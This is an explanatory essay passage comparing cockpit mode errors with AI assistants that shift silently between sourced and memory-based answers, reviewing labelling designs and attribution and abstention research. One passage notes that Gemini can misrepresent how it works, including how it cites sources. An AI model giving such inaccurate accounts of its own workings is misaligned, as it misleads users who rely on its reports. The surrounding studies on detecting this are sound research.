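A mode error happens when someone gives a machine an instruction that suits one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, attributes it to both the person and the design. The person has lost track of the mode, but the mistake is possible only because the machine interprets the same input differently in each mode.

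On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot had two descent modes that shared a knob and a display window. The pilot set an angle in degrees in one mode and a descent rate in feet per minute in the other. The captain had planned for an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the crash by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the window would have shown "-3.3" for that angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the rate the FAA gives for the planned approach.

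The French investigators thought the crew had very probably confused the two modes, but could not prove it. They also found that the pilots communicated badly and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft had no ground proximity alarm.

The display already had a label near the number showing the active mode. The FAA's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022), an English version of the investigators' advice, criticises cockpits that indicate modes in small letters and digits, because a pilot has to look straight at them and then decode them. Later A320 displays show "-3300" for the speed, so a pilot can notice the difference in the number itself without reading the label.

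Other pilots have made the mistake that likely occurred at Strasbourg. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches in the angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter switched to the speed mode, which caused a steep descent. Ten of the 12 did not notice the problem before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

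In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that when an aircraft's automation can change mode without a direct command, pilots have to keep track of changes they did not make. They had also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator, and during one approach the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that its indicator had disappeared, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing something from a display may be a poor way to alert people.

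### A chatbot that stops searching

A chat assistant with optional search can also switch modes without a command. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also start a search themselves.

Suppose a lawyer asks which courts have recently enforced a certain clause, and ChatGPT searches and links to three rulings. The lawyer then asks for the leading case, and ChatGPT answers without searching. If the missing links are the only change on the screen, the lawyer, like the pilots, has to notice that something is missing.

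The Strasbourg crew could have noticed the steep descent on other instruments, but nothing on the lawyer's screen shows that a case is invented. However, the lawyer usually has time to look up a case before filing a brief, whereas the aircraft hit the ground about 45 seconds after it began to descend.

Mode confusion explains why a lawyer trusts an answer from memory when they wrongly believe that the assistant has searched, but not why a lawyer trusts an answer they know came from memory.

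### What current products mark

One way to mark grounded answers is to keep them in a separate product. NotebookLM, which Google renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026, took this approach (*NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026). Users can hover over a citation to see the passage it refers to. Google says on the help page *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* that chat responses "only use data from your sources". But on the same page it describes experimental functions that can search the web and can be used "with or without sources".

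The same notebook can also behave differently in the Gemini app. Google explains in *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* that notebooks sync with the app, where chats can include web searches and any other Gemini tool. Someone who learned in 2025 that a notebook answered only from their documents could easily assume the same of the new functions. They can expand the "thinking steps" to see what the software is doing, but they have to think to do so.

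The Decoder's *Google's NotebookLM now runs its own cloud computer* reports that one new option finds pages through Google Search and adds them to the notebook automatically. An answer based on those pages is still grounded in sources, but the user did not choose them and may never have read them.

General assistants usually mark a searched answer with links. Gemini shows a Sources button when links are available, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. Google describes the links as related to parts of the response, which is weaker than saying the response is based on them. A missing button means only that Gemini provided no links, so the answer may have come from memory or from text the user pasted in. The page describes no separate notice for answers from memory.

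After Gemini had written an answer, the user could press a button to double-check it. The feature searched Google and highlighted a statement in green if it found similar content, or in orange if it found content that differed. Google warned in 2024 that the link for a green statement was not necessarily what Gemini had used to write it. When Gemini was still called Bard, Techlicious explained that Google had too little information to evaluate text without a highlight.

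These colours therefore indicated whether a statement matched information on the web, not where the statement came from. A fact given from memory could turn green, while an accurate summary of a private contract would probably stay plain because the contract is not online. Google may since have dropped the feature. Its May 2026 help index listed an article about viewing related sources and double-checking responses. In the August index, the article's title no longer mentioned double-checking, although the section heading above it still did.

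Some legal products let the lawyer choose the mode. LawNext's *LexisNexis Launches Protégé General AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025 LexisNexis added a switch between its legal AI and general models such as GPT-5 in the same workspace. On a British product page, *Protégé™ General AI*, LexisNexis suggests exploring the open web in the general mode and then confirming legal points in the legal one. This is sensible, but it depends on the lawyer remembering which mode produced a sentence.

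The division became less clear that December, when LexisNexis announced that users could base answers in its general mode on any mixture of LexisNexis content, the web and their own documents, with labelled sources. According to LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025), the software now also checks anything it recognises as a legal citation and links it through Shepard's, the company's service for finding out whether a case is still good law. Such a link is good evidence that a case exists, but not that it supports the claim it is cited for. Legal claims without a citation don't get this check.

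Putting both modes in a trusted legal workspace could encourage over-trust. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that AI answers gain credibility from appearing in tools people already trust. She offers no data of her own, but Brinsa suggested something similar about Irys and Westlaw.

### Highlighting doubtful content or hiding it

A product could change an answer's text instead of labelling it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared several ways of doing this with 148 IBM employees. Each participant imagined being a journalist and read four ChatGPT biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were false.

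One group saw the biographies unchanged. For two other groups, the researchers highlighted either the false claims in orange or the true ones in blue. For the remaining two, they either removed the false claims and marked the gaps, or made the false claims vaguer. For example, a false claim that someone moved to Paris in 1950 might become a claim that they moved to another country in the 1950s.

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open a Wikipedia page to check. At the end, they rated their trust in the system.

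| Display | Trust in the system (1–5) | Perceived correctness of the answer (1–5) | Correct judgements (%) | Opened the link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78 | 58 |
| False claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66 | 37 |
| True claims highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78 | 60 |
| False claims removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86 | 59 |
| False claims made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90 | 56 |

Removing false claims or making them vague raised trust and perceived correctness compared with the other three displays. Participants also made more correct judgements with either of these displays than when the false claims were highlighted. Ratings of completeness and other aspects of quality did not differ significantly, perhaps because participants knew too little about the people to notice what was missing.

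The increase in trust was to be expected, because the answers were better. Do and Geyer used labels from human fact-checkers and assumed they were perfect, so the altered biographies contained no known errors. Real software would miss some false claims and hide some true ones. The judgement task also favoured removal. Every statement that participants judged came from the original biography, so they could correctly reject any that were missing from the shortened version.

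Highlighting the false claims gave participants the same information. They could also have scored 100% by rejecting every highlighted claim, but this group averaged 66%. Perhaps some participants thought the orange highlighting was for emphasis. The group also opened the Wikipedia link least often. Its link use and number of correct judgements did not differ significantly from those of the group with unchanged biographies, but there is no sign that the highlights made people check more.

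Claims from memory should not be treated as Do and Geyer treated false ones, because at the 60% accuracy assumed in the worked example, removing every claim without a source would delete three true claims for every two false ones. Hiding a model's errors could also lead people to think too highly of it, and then trust it too much in a product that doesn't hide them. Do and Geyer warn against applying their findings to high-stakes decisions.

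### Four places to put a label

If a product keeps the whole answer, its designers still have to decide where to put the label. Suppose a lawyer uploads a contract and asks whether the client can leave it early. The assistant replies in three sentences. The first two come from the contract: either party may end the agreement on 60 days' notice, and a party that leaves in the first year must pay a fee. The third, that courts have generally upheld such fees, comes from memory.

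As in the worked example, suppose each check counts as a loss of 10 units and each undetected error as a loss of 100. The two sentences from the contract are each 95% likely to be accurate, and the third, from memory, is 60% likely to be. The expected loss is 5 + 5 + 40 = 50 units with no checks, 30 with all three sentences checked, and 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 with only the third checked. The table shows what a lawyer might reasonably do if each label were the only clue.

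| Placement | Example of the label | Sentences checked | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes", under every answer | None, out of habit | 50 |
| Mode label for the session | "Contract mode", at the top of the window | None | 50 |
| Mark on the answer | "Partly from memory" | All three | 30 |
| Mark on each sentence | "Contract", "Contract", "From memory" | The third | 20 |

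A standing disclaimer appears under every answer, so it cannot help the lawyer tell one from another. A lawyer who obeyed it and checked everything would spend only 30 units, but would waste time every day checking good summaries. Do and Geyer did not test a disclaimer, but they doubt that general warnings are enough, since even highlighting particular claims did not increase checking in their study.

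The session label accurately describes the lawyer's setting but is misleading about the third sentence. It was a good guide while the questions concerned the contract, but not once the lawyer asked something the contract could not fully answer. A session label works better when the whole session has no sources. The label "General mode" might lead a careful lawyer to check all three sentences.

When a single label covers the whole answer, its wording matters most. "Source: contract.pdf" would be true of only two of the three sentences, and a lawyer who applied it to all three would check none. "Partly from memory" gives a better result because the average expected loss is about 17 units per sentence, enough to justify checking all three. But this depends on the answer being short. If only one sentence in 30 came from memory, the average loss would fall to about 6 units, and a lawyer who could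 not tell which sentence it was would do better to check none.

Marking each sentence avoids this problem, and the technology to do it partly exists. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes links that come with the start and end positions of the text they belong to. A developer could use these positions to shade the sentences that have a web source and mark the rest differently.

A mark also has to stay with the text when someone copies it. If the lawyer pastes the third sentence into an outline, a coloured background may disappear, and colleagues will then know no more about where the sentence came from than those who received Copeland's outline. The words "from memory" in the sentence itself would be harder to lose. They also change what people are already reading, as the "-3300" does on later A320 displays.

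### How labels can fail

The figure of 20 units assumes that the software marks every sentence from memory and that the lawyer notices every mark. Let *s* be the share of such sentences that the lawyer ends up checking, and suppose that the lawyer skips everything else. Then:

expected cost = 50 − 30*s*

Any increase in *s* helps a lawyer who used to check nothing. But a lawyer who used to check everything had an expected cost of 30 units, and will be worse off with the label if *s* is below two thirds. For example, if the software marks 80% of the sentences written from memory and the lawyer notices 80% of the marks, the lawyer checks 64% of those sentences and the expected cost rises to 30.8 units.

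Unmarked text can do harm by seeming verified, because the label gives a careful person a reason to stop checking whatever it leaves out. Double-check carried the same risk, since a reader could assume that an unmarked sentence had passed when Google had been unable to evaluate it. Marking every sentence, with an "origin unknown" label where needed, would remove the ambiguity. It would also make the page busier, and people may stop noticing marks that appear everywhere.

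A "sourced" mark can also be wrong. Software can record with certainty whether a search ran and which documents were in the context, but not which words in the answer came from those documents, because the model draws on its context and its parameters together. Marks on single sentences are therefore estimates, even when they look precise. Asking the model which words came from the documents does not solve this. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

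Marking a sentence from memory as sourced is the worse of the two possible mistakes. The lawyer skips a check and expects to lose 40 units instead of 10, an added loss of 30. If the software marks a contract sentence as coming from memory, the lawyer spends 10 units on a check to avoid an expected loss of 5, an added loss of only 5. Software that is unsure should therefore mark a sentence as coming from memory whenever the chance of this is above one in seven. This rule would produce many unnecessary marks, and it stops being sensible if people learn to ignore the label as a result.

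Answers with no source at all are much easier to mark. If the user has supplied no text and no search has run in the conversation, the software can label the whole answer "no source" without tracing individual sentences. This label would have applied to the answers ChatGPT gave Schwartz. It would not have appeared when a false citation was added during an edit, because the lawyer's draft was in the context.

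### Evidence from everyday use

There seems to be no published field study that randomly assigned users of an AI assistant to see or not see a label on answers without a source. It is therefore unknown whether such labels make people check answers more in ordinary work, or how long any effect lasts. Do and Geyer's experiment took about half an hour, which is too short to show whether people get used to a label.

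Aviation's longer record is discouraging for labels that only display a mode. NASA researchers wrote in 2020 that mode confusion was still prevalent among airline crews after decades of use (*Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*).

Alarms have done better. In the five years before 1975, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a controllable airliner into the ground. The FAA then required an alarm that sounds when the ground is dangerously close. From 1979, it lists only three more such accidents, one in 1985 and two in 1989. Other safety improvements may have contributed to the decline. But early versions of the alarm sounded needlessly so often that France did not require them, and Air Inter had not fitted one to the aircraft that crashed.

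The closest equivalent for a lawyer would be a warning that appears when they copy or file text citing a case that software cannot find. Like the ground alarm, it would respond to a danger that software can detect, and it would interrupt the lawyer, who would not have to look for it. It would miss real cases cited for the wrong point, and lawyers would learn to dismiss it if false warnings were frequent.

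Companies that run assistants could test labels by showing "from memory" marks to a random half of their users and recording how often people in each half open a source or search for a claim before copying it. They would need to run the test for months to find out whether people stop noticing the marks. They would also need to count checks on unmarked sentences, because even if the labels doubled the checking of marked text, people could miss more errors overall if they stopped checking the rest.

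## Signals from the model that an answer comes from memory

To label a sentence "from memory", a system first has to work out where the sentence came from. Researchers estimate this by measuring how much the supplied document changed the answer, comparing the answer with the document, or reading the model's internal activity. Developers can also train or instruct a model to decline to answer when it lacks a source, or to express doubt in its own words.

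### Measuring the influence of a document

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so researchers can compare the probability of its actual answer with and without the document:

influence = log p(answer | question, document) − log p(answer | question)

The vertical bar means "given", and the logarithms are natural. Suppose a lawyer asks how much notice a contract requires, and the model answers "60 days". If that answer has a probability of 0.60 with the contract and 0.02 without it, the influence is log(0.60/0.02), or 3.4, because the contract made the answer 30 times as likely. The lawyer then asks whether courts uphold early-termination fees. If the model's answer has a probability of 0.60 with the contract and 0.55 without it, the influence is 0.09, and the model would have been almost as likely to give that answer from memory alone.

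The measure can also be negative. If an answer has a probability of 0.60 without the document and 0.10 with it, the influence is −1.8, which means the model kept to an answer the document made less likely. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls it "parametric overreliance" when a model relies on its own knowledge instead of the retrieved documents.

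Influence can be low even when the model used the document. Thirty days is a common notice period, so a model might guess it with a probability of 0.40 without seeing the contract. If the contract raises that to 0.95, the influence is only 0.9, although the contract states the answer. A system that marked every low-influence sentence as coming from memory would also mark facts from the document that are easy to guess.

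The result also depends on the instructions left in the prompt when the document is removed. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) used different instructions for its test without documents, because "answer only from the context" makes no sense when there is no context. Part of any difference between the two conditions may therefore come from the instructions.

### Influence without support

Influence refers to what caused the model to write a claim, and support refers to whether the document backs that claim. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. The table gives an example of each combination of influence and support for a lawyer's contract.

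| | The contract supports the claim | The contract does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | The model copies the notice period | The model mistakes the renewal period for the notice period |
| Low influence | The model states a familiar legal rule that the contract also quotes | The model names a case from memory |

A label based on support is a better guide to what to check than one based on influence alone. It would flag the misread renewal period and the case, which are the two claims that need checking. A label based on influence alone would miss the misreading and flag the familiar rule, which the lawyer could confirm in the contract. However, a support label does not show whether the model misread the contract or never used it.

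Neither measure establishes that a claim is true, because the document may be wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models questions with five passages each and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When no passage held the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing a singer's name with another, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Such answers would probably have passed both an influence measure and a support check.

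### Removing parts of the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed ContextCite, a method for identifying which sentences in a context influenced a claim. It removes a random selection of sentences and calculates how likely the model is to write the same claim without them. It repeats this, usually at least 32 times, then fits a linear equation in which each sentence raises or lowers the log odds of the claim by a fixed amount, its score. The fitting sets most scores to zero because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. If no sentence has a high score, the claim probably came from the model's parameters.

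The researchers tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the sentences it scored highest generally reduced the probability of the claim at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods. One alternative, adding up the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each earlier word, worked almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. Llama was also better at judging whether its own answer was correct when it saw only the sentences ContextCite scored highest than when it saw the whole context.

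The main drawback is the 32 extra passes through the model. Removing one sentence at a time would take 98 passes for one of the researchers' examples, and would miss a fact that the document states twice, because one copy remains when the other is removed. One extra pass without the document is enough to check whether the document mattered at all.

Repetition within an answer can make a sentence drawn from the source look as if it came from memory. When ContextCite scores a later sentence, it leaves the earlier part of the answer in place. If an assistant gives a contract's notice period in its first sentence and repeats it in its third, the model can copy the period from the first sentence even after the contract is removed.

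### Checking each sentence against the source

An entailment check tests whether a source supports each sentence of an answer. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A classifier compares each sentence with passages from the source and labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If no passage entails a sentence, the system can mark it as unsupported. The check works for any assistant because it requires only the answer and the source, with no information about how the model produced the answer.

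Setiawan tested a variation in which the model answered each question twice, once from the passages and once from memory. If the model was confident in its answer from memory and a classifier found that a passage contradicted it, the system abstained. A simpler version abstained whenever the wording of the two answers differed too much. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. The classifier version kept more correct answers but failed when the model's memory and the edited passage gave the same wrong answer. Both versions require a second answer to every question, and Setiawan presents them as ways to diagnose the problem rather than finished products.

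Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an entailment classifier on its own in *Sufficient Context*. They used 115 questions with accompanying texts, which people had labelled according to whether the text held enough information to answer. The classifier received the correct answer and checked whether the text entailed it. When it reported entailment, it was right 94% of the time, but it recognised only 73% of the texts that held enough information. If a label for unsupported sentences made mistakes at the same rate, it would wrongly flag 27 of every 100 supported sentences. Searching the text for the answer was almost as accurate overall, at 81% compared with the classifier's 83%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, reached 93% without being given the answer.

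Checking one passage at a time also misses claims that depend on two. For example, one clause of a contract may set a fee for leaving in the first year, and another may give the start date. The claim that the client would owe the fee if they left today follows only from both clauses together.

Some detectors learn to mark unsupported words directly, without a separate entailment check for each sentence. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes one of them, LettuceDetect, as efficient but poor at generalising from one model to another.

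### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model generates text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have trained detectors to find patterns in these activations that accompany hallucinations. This method requires access to the activations, which most customers of commercial assistants don't have.

*RAGognizer* (2026) compares several hallucination detectors with context that agrees with what the model knows, with context that contradicts it, and with no context. The detectors did much worse with no context, when the model had to answer from memory. The best had an AUROC of 72.3%, and the RAGognizer detector came second with 69.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen sound answer, so guessing gives 50%. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector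 at 72.3% that is set to catch 80% of hallucinations will also flag about half of the sound answers.

In that condition, software can already identify the answer as having no source. A detector would be useful for telling the user which answers from memory are wrong, but at this accuracy it would do so poorly.

Several recent detectors build on *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which tries to measure a model's use of context and memory separately. It relies on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of what the model learned in training.

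For the context score, ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens that an attention head focuses on most and measures how closely their activations resemble those of the word the model is writing. For the memory score, it translates the model's state before and after a feed-forward layer into probabilities for the next word, and measures how much the layer changed them. It then combines the scores from selected heads and layers:

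hallucination score = α × memory score − β × context score

The researchers fit the weights α and β to examples and tested the method on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. The method's best AUROC was 75% for Llama 2 7B, 82% for Llama 2 13B and 75% for Llama 3 8B. RAGAS, which compares the text of an answer with its context, scored 73%, 75% and 68%. Reading activations therefore helped, but the advantage over a method anyone can use was sometimes small.

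Later papers question what the two scores measure. According to *LUMINA* (2025), nobody had validated that such scores reflect a model's use of context and memory, and researchers have to select the heads and layers for them. *FACTUM* (2026) points out that the context score covers the entire prompt, so the user's question and the system's instructions count as context along with the documents.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that SAPLMA, an older detector based on general signs of truthfulness, does as well as ReDeEP on RAGTruth. If so, ReDeEP's performance may not come from separating context from memory. SAPLMA also generalized poorly in Sun and colleagues' tests, scoring between 70% and 80% on RAGTruth but between 50% and 61% on a second collection, which is not much better than guessing.

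### Sufficient context and abstention

A system can check whether it has enough information before it answers, rather than tracing the answer afterwards. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. A relevant text can still be insufficient, such as a page that explains only what a 404 error means when the question is which laboratory the error code supposedly came from.

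When the supplied context is insufficient, a model should abstain unless it knows the missing information. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is welcome, because retrieval often supplied the answer.

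The increase in wrong answers is more worrying. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), Rashtchian and Juan, two of the same researchers, report that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions may have been harder, so the text may not explain the whole increase.

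Newer studies only partly confirm the effect. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The researchers report that the models correctly declined to answer 54.7% of the unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it, but their figures for individual models average 53.6% without search. Much of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points on average.

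Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found the opposite in *DeclineCraft*. They asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft, using a March 2025 copy of its wiki. They tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, for 40 configurations in total. The 300 unanswerable questions were about things the wiki covered only later, such as copper horse armour. On average, the models reported lacking the answer to 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search.

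The type of question may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues included questions such as who won the 2030 World Cup, which a model can recognise as unanswerable without any documents. For these, search results only add material that might lead it to answer. A question about copper horse armour looks ordinary, but retrieved pages that list every kind of armour except copper give the model a clue that it lacks the answer.

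Both studies show that repeated searching can make abstention worse. When Thakur and colleagues let models search up to two more times, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Asked about the Sulfur Cube, one model abstained after its first search, but then searched again and answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube. A user who sees that an assistant has searched several times may think its answer is well founded, even though the repeated searching has made it less likely to abstain when it finds nothing.

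Google has nevertheless built repeated searching into a product for businesses. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient, identifies what is missing and prompts another search. The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. But the test scored answers against known correct ones, so it does not show whether the system stops when none of the collections contains the answer.

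A strict instruction can prevent a model from answering from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* tested a model that was told to answer only from its context and received three irrelevant passages with each question. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% correctly when it had no passages and could use its memory. A user of such a system would rarely mistake an answer from memory for a sourced one, but would lose many correct answers.

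Joren and colleagues also found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context, so abstaining every time would lose those correct answers. To decide when to abstain, they combined the sufficiency check with the model's estimate of its own confidence. This raised the share of the models' given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

### Expressions of doubt

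An assistant that answers from memory can warn the user in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such warnings on 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could use other sources.

One group saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. For a second group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

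First-person doubt reduced people's overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of their final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal doubt, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, and neither differed significantly from the group that saw no doubt. But the two kinds of wording did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment does not show that first-person doubt works better.

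The researchers also analysed right and wrong AI answers separately. Every question had only two possible answers, so their accuracy figures show how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Agreement when the AI was right (%) | Agreement when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI group with no doubt | 88.5 | 67.0 |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2 | 56.4 |
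| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2 | 48.0 |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8 | 67.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1 | 52.0 |
| No AI (answers that happened to match) | 77.9 | 35.3 |

The first-person group was also less likely to accept wrong answers that included no expression of doubt. The impersonal group accepted those answers as often as people who never saw doubt expressed. First-person wording may therefore make people warier of the assistant in general, while impersonal wording makes them warier of the particular answer. Impersonal wording would then be more useful for marking a change from a document to memory. This comparison is exploratory and involves only four wrong answers, so it needs confirmation.

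First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. Their average rating fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. The average in the impersonal group was 3.36.

Some over-reliance on the AI remained even when it expressed doubt. People without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, because the AI was wrong half the time and nearly everyone without it searched the web instead.

Real assistants would need to express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. The Minecraft test suggests that this remains a problem in 2026. Without retrieval, models replied that they didn't know in only 17.1% of the cases where they could not have known the answer. Sometimes they replied that the thing asked about did not exist. Even after a search, Qwen3 32B replied that copper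 horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 armour points, when the correct answer is 4. Extended reasoning made models without retrieval less likely to reply that they didn't know in 8 of 13 cases and more likely in none. With one search, newer and larger models were no better at indicating when they didn't know.

Expressions of doubt also don't show whether an answer comes from a source or from memory. A model may be right to state a textbook fact from memory with confidence, and right to doubt its reading of an ambiguous contract it was given. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people who saw expressions of doubt thought the system had been unable to answer, for example because it had found nothing or had found conflicting information. A few thought it wanted to avoid liability or seem more human. The lawyer would learn more from "The contract doesn't cover this, but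 from memory" than from "I'm not sure", because the first identifies the claim that needs a source.

### What a useful signal requires

A signal has to appear when it is warranted and only then. Developers can make a model admit ignorance more often, but it may then do so even when it has the answer. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, admitted ignorance on 89.3% of unanswerable questions after one search, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

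The warning also has to appear where the answer stops relying on the document. A warning at the start of every answer would be no more useful than a standing disclaimer. An influence measure or an entailment check can run as soon as a sentence is complete, so the system could add the warning before showing that sentence. This would make answers slower and more expensive.

Finally, the signal has to change what people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 23% of the answers that expressed no doubt and 34% of those that did. Suppose a perfectly accurate "from memory" label had the same effect on 100 recalled answers, 40 of them wrong, and that searching always exposed a wrong answer. Undetected errors would fall from about 31 to 26.

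A more specific message might work better. Google's sufficiency check already produces a note of what is missing, which the system currently uses to guide its next search. An assistant could use such a note to tell the lawyer that the contract sets a fee but that nothing in the supplied text establishes whether courts enforce it. The lawyer would then know what to look up.
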